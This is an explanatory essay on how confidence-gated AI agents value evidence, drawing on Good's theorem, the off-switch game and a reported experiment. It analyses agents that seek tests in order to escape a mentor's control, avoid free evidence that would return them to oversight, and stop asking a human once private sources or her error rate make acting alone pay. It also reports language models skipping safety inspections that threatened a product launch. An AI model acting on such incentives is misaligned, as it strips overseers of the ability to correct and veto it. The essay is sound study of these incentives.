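# Evidence gathering by agents that must defer while their models disagree

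## Deference, disagreement and the value of information

Artificial agents often have to act before they know which model of their surroundings is right. In one family of safety designs, the agent acts on its own when the hypotheses it takes seriously agree, and defers to a person or another trusted policy when they conflict. Evidence that resolves the conflict therefore both informs the next decision and lets the agent make that decision itself.

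A program that controls the pressure in a chemical plant has two rival models of a relief valve, one in which the valve is sound and opens when the pressure gets too high, and one in which it sticks. Running at full pressure is worth 10 units if the valve is sound and −20 if it sticks, while running at reduced pressure is worth 2 units either way. The program assigns a probability of 0.8 to the valve being sound, but its designers have added a rule that the human operator sets the pressure while both models remain credible. At any time, the program can test the valve by nudging it a few degrees and measuring the resistance. Would it run the test, leave the valve alone, or have no reason to prefer either?

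The story as told leaves this open, because the answer depends on what the controller maximizes, what exactly ends the operator's control, and who produces the evidence.

### The terms

A *world model* is a hypothesis that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The agent's *credence* in a world model is the probability it assigns to that model, and its *posterior* is its credence after receiving evidence. An agent *conditionalizes* when it updates its credences by Bayes' rule.

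The *plausible set* contains the hypotheses the agent still takes seriously when it decides. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an exact definition. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and includes them from the top until together they hold more than a fixed fraction β of the total credence. If β is 0.9, the plant controller must keep both of its models, since the more probable one holds only 0.8. The agent then follows a *worst-case rule*, choosing the policy whose lowest expected value across the plausible set is highest. For the plant, that policy is reduced pressure, whose worst case is 2, compared with −20 for full pressure. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would choose full pressure, whose expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

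*Disagreement* is how far the hypotheses in the plausible set differ, either about what will happen or about what the agent should do. The two can come apart. If reduced pressure were the better choice on both models, they would still differ about whether the valve opens, while recommending the same action. A *gate* is the rule that decides, from a state of belief, whether the agent may act on its own, and so it matters a good deal which sort of disagreement the designers wrote into it. The plant's gate opens when every model in the plausible set recommends the same pressure. While it is shut the agent *defers*: a *mentor*, here the operator, chooses the action. (A weaker form of deference gives the other party only a veto.)

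An *experiment* is any action whose result can change the agent's credences, such as nudging the valve or asking the operator a question. Asking differs from handing over because the agent that asks keeps control. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents built on language models handle uncertainty, makes this point about requests for clarification.

Some current systems run experiments to settle disagreements. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system for checking the results of long AI tasks. When several attempts at a task conflict on some claim, the system looks for the check that best separates the candidate values, runs it, and discards the candidates that the evidence contradicts. It favours checks with high expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the right value. Information gain differs from the *value of information*,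 which is the expected value of deciding after seeing a result minus the expected value of deciding without it. A test that revealed which factory made the valve might remove much uncertainty and still have no value, because the controller would set the same pressure whatever the result. An agent whose goal is the plant's output would therefore need some other reason to run the test, though an agent whose goal is information gain would run it anyway.

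### Imposed and chosen deference

Two controllers can hand over to the operator at the same moment for unrelated reasons. When deference is *imposed*, the rule requiring it is not part of the agent's goal. The controller's goal depends only on output, and the gate restricts how the controller may pursue that goal. When deference is *chosen*, the agent hands over because it expects the other party to do better by the agent's own standard.

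*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) analyzes deference that an agent chooses. It defines deferring to an expert as preferring that any decision rest on the expert's opinions instead of one's own. Deference can be limited to particular questions, so one may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Machine-learning research on "learning to defer" follows similar logic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that the best deferral rule takes the expert's performance into account and does not simply defer wherever the model is least certain. An uncertain controller gains nothing by handing a decision to an operator who is even more uncertain.

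The two kinds can differ widely in the plant example. If the operator knows the valve's true condition and picks the better pressure for it, handing over is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 units, against 4 for acting alone. An output-maximizing controller would then hand over even without a gate. If the operator instead always plays safe and picks reduced pressure, handing over is worth only 2 units. The controller would never choose it, and a gate that forces it to hand over lowers its average output by 2 units.

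*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a loss of this kind under most goals an agent might have. The exception is an agent that is unsure of its objective and treats human intervention as evidence about it, as in the off-switch game. This exception weakens if the human chooses erratically or the agent is overconfident.

### What an experiment can do to a credence

Suppose a sound valve moves smoothly in nine tests out of ten, and a sticking valve in two out of ten. If the controller's initial credence that the valve is sound is 0.8, it expects a smooth result with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A smooth result would raise its credence to 0.72/0.76, or about 0.95. A rough result has probability 0.24 and would lower its credence to 0.08/0.24, or one third. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the results, is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the same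 as the initial credence.

This holds for every agent that conditionalizes. For a hypothesis H and a possible result E,

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E),

and the right-hand side is the expected posterior. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the equality in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A likely small move in one direction has to balance an unlikely large move in the other, as in the valve test, where a 76% chance of gaining about 0.15 offsets a 24% chance of losing about 0.47. No honest test exists that the controller can expect, on average, to make it more confident that the valve is sound.

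An agent can choose the spread of the posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economic analysis of how one party can influence another by choosing what evidence to produce, point out that Bayes' law fixes the expectation of the posteriors and otherwise leaves their distribution free. A useless test leaves the controller's credence at 0.8, while a perfect one moves it to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2. Tests between these extremes trade the size of a move against its likelihood, but the average must still be 0.8. No test can therefore bring the credence to 0.9 or above with a probability greater than 8/9, because 0.9 times that probability cannot exceed 0.8.

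The equality also holds only under the agent's own beliefs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* distinguishes an agent's expectation of its own posterior from its expectation of the posterior of someone who starts from different beliefs. An operator who thinks the valve is equally likely to stick or not would give a smooth result a probability of only 0.55, and would therefore expect the test to lower the controller's credence from 0.8 to about 0.67 on average. The controller and the operator can agree fully about how the test works and still disagree about which way it will probably push the gate.

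### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds close relatives of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and L. J. Savage's 1954 textbook.

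With two hypotheses and two actions the proof takes a few lines. Call the actions A and B, and the possible results of the observation e and f. For action A and result e, take A's utility under each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability that the hypothesis is true *and* e occurs, and add the two products. Call the sum A(e), and define A(f), B(e) and B(f) in the same way. The expected utility of A without looking is A(e) + A(f), and that of B is B(e) + B(f), so

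value of deciding now = max[A(e) + A(f), B(e) + B(f)].

An agent that looks first picks whichever action has the higher expected utility on its posterior. After result e that is the action with the larger of A(e) and B(e), since these are the posterior expected utilities multiplied by the same number, the probability of e. So

value of looking first = max[A(e), B(e)] + max[A(f), B(f)].

The first maximum is at least A(e) and the second is at least A(f), so looking first is worth at least as much as A. By the same reasoning it is worth at least as much as B. It is worth strictly more when no single action is best after both results.

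For the valve, full pressure scores 6.4 on a smooth result and −2.4 on a rough one; reduced pressure scores 1.52 and 0.48. If the controller could choose freely, without the gate, deciding now would be worth 4. Testing first, then running at full pressure if the valve moves smoothly and at reduced pressure if it does not, would be worth 6.4 + 0.48 = 6.88. The value of information is therefore 6.88 − 4 = 2.88 units.

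Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* takes a picture from Ramsey's note that connects this with the spread of the posteriors. For the valve, the expected utility of the best available action can be plotted against the credence that the valve is sound. The line is flat at 2 while reduced pressure is best, then bends upward at a credence of about 0.73, where full pressure becomes best. When a line only ever bends upward, its average height over a spread of points is at least its height at their average. Since the expected posterior equals the prior, spreading the credence out cannot lower expected utility, and it raises it when the posteriors fall on both sides of the bend.

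The guarantee is about expected results. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates it with a bettor who can hear a free tip before backing a racehorse. The tip may mislead, but before hearing it, the bettor can still expect to do better by listening.

### The assumptions, and the one a gate breaks

Good's proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) showed that free evidence can be bad for agents with imprecise probabilities, even without a gate.

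The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best action. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects his captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him update on the *denial* of whatever he observes, so he does well not to look. More ordinary failures matter for software. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and that for any non-zero chance of failing at it, there is some situation in which an expected-utility maximizer should refuse free evidence.

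The observation must also use no money or time and cause no lost opportunities. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye makes this precise by requiring that neither performing the experiment nor its result affect the utility of any outcome in the decisions ahead. The experiment also must not disturb what it measures. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A valve test that scratched the valve would violate the same condition.

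Finally, Good's theorem assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged, but a gate is designed to change them. At a credence of 0.8 in a sound valve, the plant's gate is shut and the controller may not set any pressure. A smooth result would raise that credence above 0.9, remove the sticking model from the plausible set, and let the controller run at full pressure. A rough result would leave both models in the set and the operator in charge. The test therefore offers a chance of gaining control as well as information, and the theorem doesn't account for the value of that chance.

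Gathering evidence can also shrink the controller's options. If the controller starts at a credence of 0.92, with the gate open, a rough result lowers the credence to about 0.59, both models return to the plausible set, and the operator takes over. Ye describes gathering evidence as a gain in flexibility, because an agent that looks can still follow any plan that ignores the result and can also follow plans that respond to it. With a gate, the agent may lose some plans that ignore the result. Here, the controller can no longer carry out "full pressure, whatever the test shows". The proof fails at the claim that the second maximum is at least A(f), because that claim assumes A is still available after f. How much the controller loses depends on what the operator does. After a rough result the controller would turn the pressure down itself, so it loses nothing if the operator does the same.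 If the operator shuts the plant down, for a payoff of zero, the controller loses 2 units in that branch.

Handing over a decision can give an agent information, and here too the options change. Neth observes that an agent that submits a proposal for approval cannot carry it out after learning that the human rejects it. Wanting to learn is therefore separate from wanting to defer, even for an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions.

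*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested how language models behave when inspecting evidence can take away an option. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them now the latest, chose between inspecting safety evidence and launching a product at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When inspection was free and carried no obligations, all four models inspected every time, as Good's theorem implies they should. When inspection was still free but the models had to fix any problem they found, which could delay or cancel the launch, OpenAI's o3 inspected in 40% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected every time. When the duty to fix problems remained but the threat of cancellation was removed, o3 inspected in 86% of trials and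 Sonnet in 96%, which suggests that most of the reluctance came from the threat to the launch.

The result is suggestive at best. It rests on 50 scenarios, some of which Tafveez picked because models had seldom inspected in them before. In the larger benchmark, models inspected more often when warned that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review, and perhaps cancellation, than when they faced an ordinary retrieval fee. Their inspection rates also depended only loosely on the odds, changing by at most 21 percentage points when the stated chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70%.

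## How a gate changes what an experiment is worth

In the chemical plant example, the payoffs differ by action and the operator could behave in several ways, which makes it hard to see how the gate alone affects the value of a test. A smaller invented example removes those complications. An agent has two world models and two actions. The first action is right if the first model is true, and the second if the second is. The right action has a payoff of 1, and the wrong one has a payoff of 0. The agent's credence in the first model is p. The agent may act only when its credence in one of the models is at least 0.9. Otherwise a mentor acts, and the agent's expected payoff is m, whatever the agent believes. The simplest such mentor picks the right action with probability m whichever model is true.

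The agent maximizes its expected payoff, conditionalizes on what it sees, and knows where the threshold lies. Tests are free.

Similar designs are in use. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, call the arrangement "confidence-gated autonomy" and give the example of a coding agent that states 92% confidence in a change before committing it. Their gate depends on a number that the agent reports and could inflate, whereas the gate here depends on the credence itself, which only evidence can change.

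### When a test can open the gate

Let the mentor be worth 0.6 and let p be 0.8, so the gate is shut. The agent can run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever model is true. It assigns a positive result, which favours the first model, a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That result would raise its credence in the first model to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941. A negative result has probability 0.32 and would lower that credence to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

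An ungated agent with no mentor gains nothing from this test. Without the test, the agent takes the first action and expects 0.80. With the test, it takes the first action after a positive result and is indifferent after a negative one, so it still expects 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. This situation is common. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that each action is usually best over a whole region of beliefs, and that evidence too weak to move the agent out of that region has no value to it. Here the first action is best at any belief of 0.5 or above, and a negative result lowers the agent's belief only to 0.5.

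The gated agent sees the same test very differently. Without the test the mentor acts and the agent expects 0.60. With the test, it gets to act after a positive result and leaves the matter to the mentor after a negative one, so it expects

0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.832.

The test is worth 0.232 to the gated agent. Of this, 0.032 is ordinary value of information. An agent free to act or call the mentor would also gain this much from the test, going from 0.80 to 0.832, because after a negative result it would prefer the mentor's 0.6 to its own 0.5. The other 0.2 is the difference between the 0.80 that the gated agent expects it could get by acting now and the 0.60 that the gate leaves it with. A perfect test is worth 0.4 to the gated agent and 0.2 to the ungated one, so the difference is again 0.2.

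A test is worth nothing to the gated agent unless its accuracy is above about 69%. Below that, even a positive result leaves the credence under 0.9, so the gate stays shut and the mentor acts whatever the result. Just above 69%, a positive result opens the gate, and the test's value jumps to about 0.18. For an ungated agent without a mentor, a test is worth nothing until its accuracy passes 80%. Its value then rises gradually from zero. So only the gated agent has a reason to run a test that is between 69% and 80% accurate.

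No test can leave the agent in this position worse off. At worst, the mentor acts, as would have happened without the test.

### When a test can close it

Now start the agent at p = 0.92, with the same mentor and the same 80% test. The gate is open, and the agent expects 0.92 if it acts at once. A positive result has probability 0.752 and would raise its credence to about 0.979. A negative one has probability 0.248 and would lower it to about 0.742, which is under the threshold, so the mentor would take over. With the test the agent expects

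0.752 × 0.979 + 0.248 × 0.6 ≈ 0.885.

The test lowers the gated agent's expected value by about 0.035, so the agent would give up as much as that to avoid it, even though the test is free. An ungated agent would be indifferent, since it would still take the first action, which it values at 0.742. The gated agent would prefer that action too, but it must defer to a mentor, whose choice it values at 0.6. It therefore loses 0.142 in the branch where it defers, which has probability 0.248, for an expected loss of 0.142 × 0.248 ≈ 0.035.

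The agent would still want a perfect test, which would raise its value from 0.92 to 1. A test with less than about 56% accuracy is harmless, because no single result can shut the gate. The agent avoids tests with accuracy between 56% and about 88%, because a negative result shuts the gate while the agent still thinks it would do better than the mentor. Above 88%, a negative result pushes the credence below 0.6, where the agent prefers to defer, so the test is worth having. The most damaging test is the weakest one that can shut the gate. At just over 56% accuracy, it would stop the agent about 45% of the time, on evidence that barely changes its credence, and lower the agent's value by about 0.13.

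People can have the same reason to stay ignorant when they distrust whoever will act on what they learn, including their later selves. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone whose preferences change over time and who cannot commit to what they will consume later. When they hold certain beliefs, this person stops learning about the future harm a good does, even though learning is free, because their later self would respond to the results in a way they do not now endorse. The later self plays the mentor's role, since the present self would rather not trigger its choices.

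### Options that depend on the evidence

In economics, Sulganik and Zilcha (1996) give a general account of such cases in *The Value of Information*, which studies agents whose available actions depend on the signal they receive. They mention managers who may not trade their firm's shares once they hold inside information, and managers whose shareholders relax restrictions on them after good news. Such an agent cannot ignore what it learns, so more information can leave it worse off.

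Giving the informed agent more options after every signal does not fix this. In one of Sulganik and Zilcha's examples, there are two equally likely states. A fully informed agent learns the state and then has two actions available, while an uninformed agent receives a meaningless signal and has only one of those two. The uninformed agent still does better, because the informed agent can use each useful action only in the state where it doesn't pay off. The informed agent therefore always gets zero, while the uninformed agent sometimes gets a payoff by chance.

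They also prove a sufficient condition for information to be safe. For a single test, the condition is that whatever the result, the agent can still do everything it could have done without the test. At 0.8 the agent starts with only the mentor. If the mentor stays available when the gate opens, no result removes an option, so no test can hurt. At 0.92 the agent starts with both actions, and a negative result removes them, so the condition fails.

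Agents that follow the worst-case rule need a similar protection. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) proves that free information cannot lower the value such an agent can guarantee itself if it may follow policies that ignore the signal. Iskandar also gives an example of what can happen if it may not. One action always yields 0. The other yields 1 if the signal matches a hidden factor and −1 if it does not. The agent considers two hypotheses, that the signal always matches the factor and that it never does. If the agent may ignore the signal, it takes the safe action and guarantees itself 0. If it must choose a different action for each signal, it can guarantee at most −1/2. Iskandar assumes that analysts deciding whether to fund research can always disregard an inconclusive study, but a gated agent may be unable to.

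A fixed rule can cause the same problem in engineering. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) shows that better inspections never raise a structure's expected lifetime cost under the best maintenance policy. Under a simpler policy that bases repairs on the latest inspection result instead of the accumulated belief, adding a free and more accurate inspection raised that cost.

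### The jump in the graph

A graph of the agent's value against its credence p shows these effects. For an ungated agent with no mentor, the graph is a V that falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 in the middle, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. For the gated agent with a mentor worth 0.6, the graph follows the V only from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1, and is flat at 0.6 in between. At p = 0.9 the value jumps from 0.6 to 0.9.

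The value of a test with two results can be found by drawing a straight line between the points on the graph for the two possible posteriors. At the agent's present credence, the height of the line is the agent's expected value if it runs the test, and the height of the graph is its expected value if it does not. For the agent at 0.8, the line runs from a height of 0.6 at a credence of 0.5 to a height of 0.941 at a credence of 0.941. Its height at 0.8 is 0.832, far above the flat part of the graph. For the agent at 0.92, the line starts on the flat part, at a credence of 0.742, and its height at 0.92 is 0.885, which is below the graph.

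A graph is convex if no line segment joining two of its points passes below it. Good's theorem requires a convex graph and posteriors that average to the present credence. Skyrms shows that it requires little else, and that the evidence can even be an experience the agent could not put into words. A gate does not change the average, but it makes the graph non-convex.

Any jump in the middle of the graph breaks it. Suppose the agent is at exactly 0.9 and a very weak test would move it to 0.89 or 0.91 with equal probability. Without the test it expects 0.9, and with it (0.6 + 0.91)/2 = 0.755. The test provides almost no information but lowers the agent's expected value by 0.145, because half the time it moves the agent below the threshold, where the value is only 0.6. If the graph jumped down at the threshold, an agent just below it would have the same problem in reverse.

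The gate raises the value of some tests and lowers the value of others. Whitmeyer (2022) shows in *Making Information More Valuable* that a change to a decision problem makes every test at least as valuable as before, at every belief, exactly when the new value graph minus the old one is convex. His decision problems have fixed sets of actions, but the part of the argument needed here concerns only the graphs. For the gate, the difference is zero near both ends, dips to −0.3 just inside each threshold, and rises to 0.1 in the middle, so it is neither convex nor concave.

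Whitmeyer shows that banning actions outright can never make information more valuable across the board, except in trivial cases where the banned actions were useless or no useful ones remain. If the mentor had to act regardless of what the agent believed, every test would be worth zero to the agent. The value of 0.232 in the first case arises because this ban lifts when the agent becomes confident enough.

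### A mentor who does better than the agent

The two cases so far assume that the agent has a low opinion of its mentor. Now suppose the mentor is worth 0.95 and p is again 0.8. The agent is then content to defer, and the value of the test depends on whether the agent may still leave the decision to the mentor when the gate opens, which made no difference in the earlier cases.

If the open gate *permits* the agent to act, the 80% test is worth nothing, because a positive result raises the agent's credence only to 0.941 and the agent still prefers the mentor's 0.95. If the open gate *compels* the agent to act, because the mentor withdraws once the agent has qualified, a positive result leaves the agent worse off. The expected value of taking the test is then 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.95 = 0.944, slightly less than 0.95, so the agent avoids it. A trainee who suspects that passing the next assessment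 will end the supervision might avoid the assessment for the same reason.

The situation reverses just above the threshold. At 0.92, a gate that compels action makes the agent act and expect 0.92, though it would prefer to defer to the mentor. The test could now let it return to the mentor.

| Credence | Open gate | No test | 80% test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | permits | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1 |
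| 0.80 | compels | 0.950 | 0.944 | 1 |
| 0.92 | permits | 0.950 | 0.972 | 1 |
| 0.92 | compels | 0.920 | 0.972 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the test is worth 0.052, of which 0.03 comes from the chance to recover the mentor. This agent gains from evidence that undermines its opinion, because the mentor returns when the agent is in doubt.

With a gate that permits, the middle two columns contain no distortion, because the mentor is worth more than 0.9. The agent would choose to defer at every credence where the gate is shut, so the gate never changes its choice and the value graph stays convex. An agent with no gate that could call the mentor whenever it liked would have the same values. With a gate that compels, the graph is convex only if the mentor is worth exactly 0.9, because only then is there no jump. When the mentor is worth less than 0.9, the two kinds of gate have the same effect, since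 an agent confident enough to pass would rather act than defer.

In every case, the agent's behaviour depends on how reliable it believes the mentor to be. If the mentor is right 95% of the time but the agent rates it at 60%, the agent behaves as in the first two cases. It looks for tests that could free it from deferring, and once free, it avoids moderately good tests that could return it to the mentor, even though the mentor would have served it better.

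### Gates that guard something the agent does not care about

In every case above the agent welcomes a perfect test. That is because the gate and the payoff depend on the same question, namely which model is true. Many real gates exist to prevent harms that the agent's goal leaves out. Suppose that acting pays 1 whichever model is true, and that the designers want the mentor in charge, at a value of 0.6 to the agent, unless the agent has a credence of at least 0.9 in the first model, on which acting harms nobody. At p = 0.92 the agent expects 1 if it acts at once. A perfect test would bring in the mentor 8% of the time and lower its value to 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.968. The agent now has a reason to avoid even a free test that would settle the matter completely. (At p = 0.8, with the gate shut, it would seek the same test, purely for the permission.)

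Operations researchers met a version of this problem in the 1970s in chance-constrained programming, where a planner chooses the best plan among those that meet a requirement with at least a given probability. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) constructed an example in which sample information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less. In such a model, a plan that fails in 8% of cases can be acceptable until the planner learns that the present case is one of them. Blau called the result an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution, but the argument continued, and *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* still described the valuation of information in these models as anomalous.

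### More tests, more decisions and agents that ignore the gate

The agent's avoidance of the test at a credence of 0.92 depends heavily on the example allowing only one test before one decision. Suppose the agent, with the same 0.6 mentor, can run two independent 80% tests. If the results disagree, they cancel, and the agent is back at 0.92 and free to act. The gate stays shut only if both results are negative, which happens with probability 0.088 and lowers the agent's credence to about 0.42, where deferring to the mentor is better than acting. The expected value with both tests is 0.936, compared with 0.92 with none, so the agent benefits from two tests even though it would avoid a single one. A negative first result is therefore much less harmful to an agent that can keep testing after the gate shuts. Avoidance should be strongest where evidence is scarce or where a shut gate also ends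 the agent's access to tests.

Whitmeyer notes that repeating a decision makes information more valuable to an ordinary agent, since one discovery serves every round. For an agent with a gate, repetition also multiplies any losses from information. If the agent faced the same choice ten times, with one test beforehand and no evidence afterwards, the test would be worth 2.32 to the agent at 0.8 and about −0.35 to the agent at 0.92. In practice, acting is usually an experiment too, because the outcomes of earlier rounds provide evidence.

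When an agent does not know the threshold, its expected value rises steeply instead of jumping. If it thinks the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, its expected value climbs across that range and then levels off. A curve that levels off is still not convex, so the agent still avoids some evidence, now mainly near the top of the range.

The loss also depends on the assumption that m is constant. A mentor who always took the first action would be worth p to the agent, and an agent at 0.92 would lose nothing by handing over after one negative result. A mentor who saw the test result and used it could also be worth more after a negative result than before, which would reduce or remove the loss.

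Finally, the agent has to plan with the gate in mind, and not every learning algorithm produces an agent that does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learners, which learn from reward, in settings where something can replace the action the learner chose, as a shut gate does when it substitutes the mentor's action. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take the replacement into account. They can learn to steer towards situations where it happens less, and if the agent's credence is part of the situation, a test that opens the gate is one way to get there. Q-learning, which scores each action on the assumption that the learner's own best choices will follow it, converges on the policy that would be best if nothing ever replaced its actions. By that logic,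 a Q-learner at 0.8 or 0.92 would value the 80% test at zero, as an ungated agent does. Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner that ignores changes to its actions also fails to avoid damage to its own machinery, because such damage changes its actions too.

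## The off-switch game: asking as one source of evidence among several

In the off-switch game the agent chooses whether to defer, since it may always act alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering one action. The robot wants to maximize a human's utility but does not know U, the utility the action would bring her. It can take the action at once, bypassing her, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows U, so if she is rational she allows the action when U is at least zero and switches the robot off otherwise.

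Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two moves. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next-best move is the smaller of the expected loss that the human's veto prevents and the expected gain that her permission allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem, since the human's decision reveals the sign of U.

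Neth illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If she says no, the payoff is zero, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

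So deferring serves as Rob's experiment, because he learns what Alice wants by letting her decide. This is worth 8 units more than booking without deferring. Deferring helps only because her choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0 and could never beat the better of the two.

A more confident robot gains less from asking. If Rob thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but would not if asking itself reduced utility by more than half a unit, for example by bothering Alice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results of the original game depend on the assumption that getting human feedback does not itself reduce utility.

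### Answers that mislead

The theorem also depends on Alice's answer being right. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where she would like it, and L the expected loss from the cases where she would not, each weighted by its probability. In the first hotel example G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth G − L. Asking is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because a mistaken no forfeits a gain and a mistaken yes lets a loss through. Booking at once is better when

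ε > L / (G + L).

For the first hotel this threshold is 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob would still ask Alice even if she were wrong 30% of the time. For the second, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the threshold falls to about 1.2%, the figure Neth gives. If Rob thought her utility lay between −1 and 99, it would book without asking even if she gave only one wrong answer in five thousand. Neth argues more generally that no error rate above zero guarantees deference, because a sufficiently confident agent will always prefer to act.

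Above the same threshold, Rob would overrule a refusal if it could, because the chance that Alice refused by mistake outweighs the chance that she really objects, once the stakes are taken into account. For the second hotel, with an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever Alice said. Being bound by her answer therefore lowers the expected value by 0.32.

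| | Utility from −40 to 60 | Utility from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Ask, with no errors | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, with 5% errors | 16.7 | 38.45 |
| Hear the same 5% answer, then choose freely | 16.7 | 40 |

In Neth's model, the human is equally likely to err however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human. Such errors do much less damage. In the second hotel, Rob would still ask at overall error rates up to roughly 8%, because most of Alice's mistakes would concern hotels she hardly cared about either way. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will defer.

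Neth notes that a robot might doubt an answer because the channel may be noisy, or because the human may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recasts the game so that the human first sends the robot information about her preferences, and shows that she then has no incentive to lie, since the robot is trying to maximize her utility. The paper also points out that designers can introduce error by building a robot that assumes she always has a preference. A person who must choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and such a robot will treat the reversals as mistakes. If Alice must answer yes or no about hotels on which she has no settled view, Rob may conclude that she is too unreliable to ask.

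### A private source

So far Rob could learn about Alice's tastes only by asking her. Suppose it can also read her old hotel reviews, at no cost, and that they reveal whether she would like this hotel. Rob can then book it if she would and do nothing otherwise. In the first hotel example this is worth 18, the same as asking a reliable Alice, so Rob has no reason to prefer either source.

If Alice errs 5% of the time, asking her is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7, while the reviews are still worth 18. A private source can now be worth up to 1.3 more than asking her, so Rob gains by reading the reviews first and deciding without her.

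Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation that the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. With other sources of information, they write, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the reviews and Alice are equally reliable, each independently wrong 5% of the time. Rob then books without asking whenever the reviews favour the hotel, which happens 59% of the time, because booking would still be the better bet even if Alice said no. It asks her only when the reviews are unfavourable, since a yes could make booking worthwhile again. Alice can therefore still approve plans that Rob was about to drop, but she can no longer veto the ones it has come to favour. Rob's expected payoff rises from 16.7 to about 17.2.

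None of this gives Rob a reason to avoid evidence. Unlike a gated agent, Rob can make any of its three moves whatever it believes, so free evidence from any source can only help, as long as gathering it does not change how Alice behaves. The evidence can, however, make Alice's answer less useful to Rob.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula that shows how. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next-best move is

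σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how quickly the chance of permission rises with U. A correction means the human overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot learns more, σ² and the first term both shrink towards zero. The second term remains if the human is noisy, because she sometimes overrides the robot when it is right. A robot that learns enough will therefore stop asking a noisy human, unless its best estimate of U is exactly zero.

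With a rational human, the robot never reaches that point. The theorem holds for any belief, including one formed after reading every review, so even a robot that knows U exactly loses nothing by waiting. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for robots that learn from stated preferences before they choose. Such a robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational, but if her rationality is limited, it stays only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about her utility, and even then it may not.

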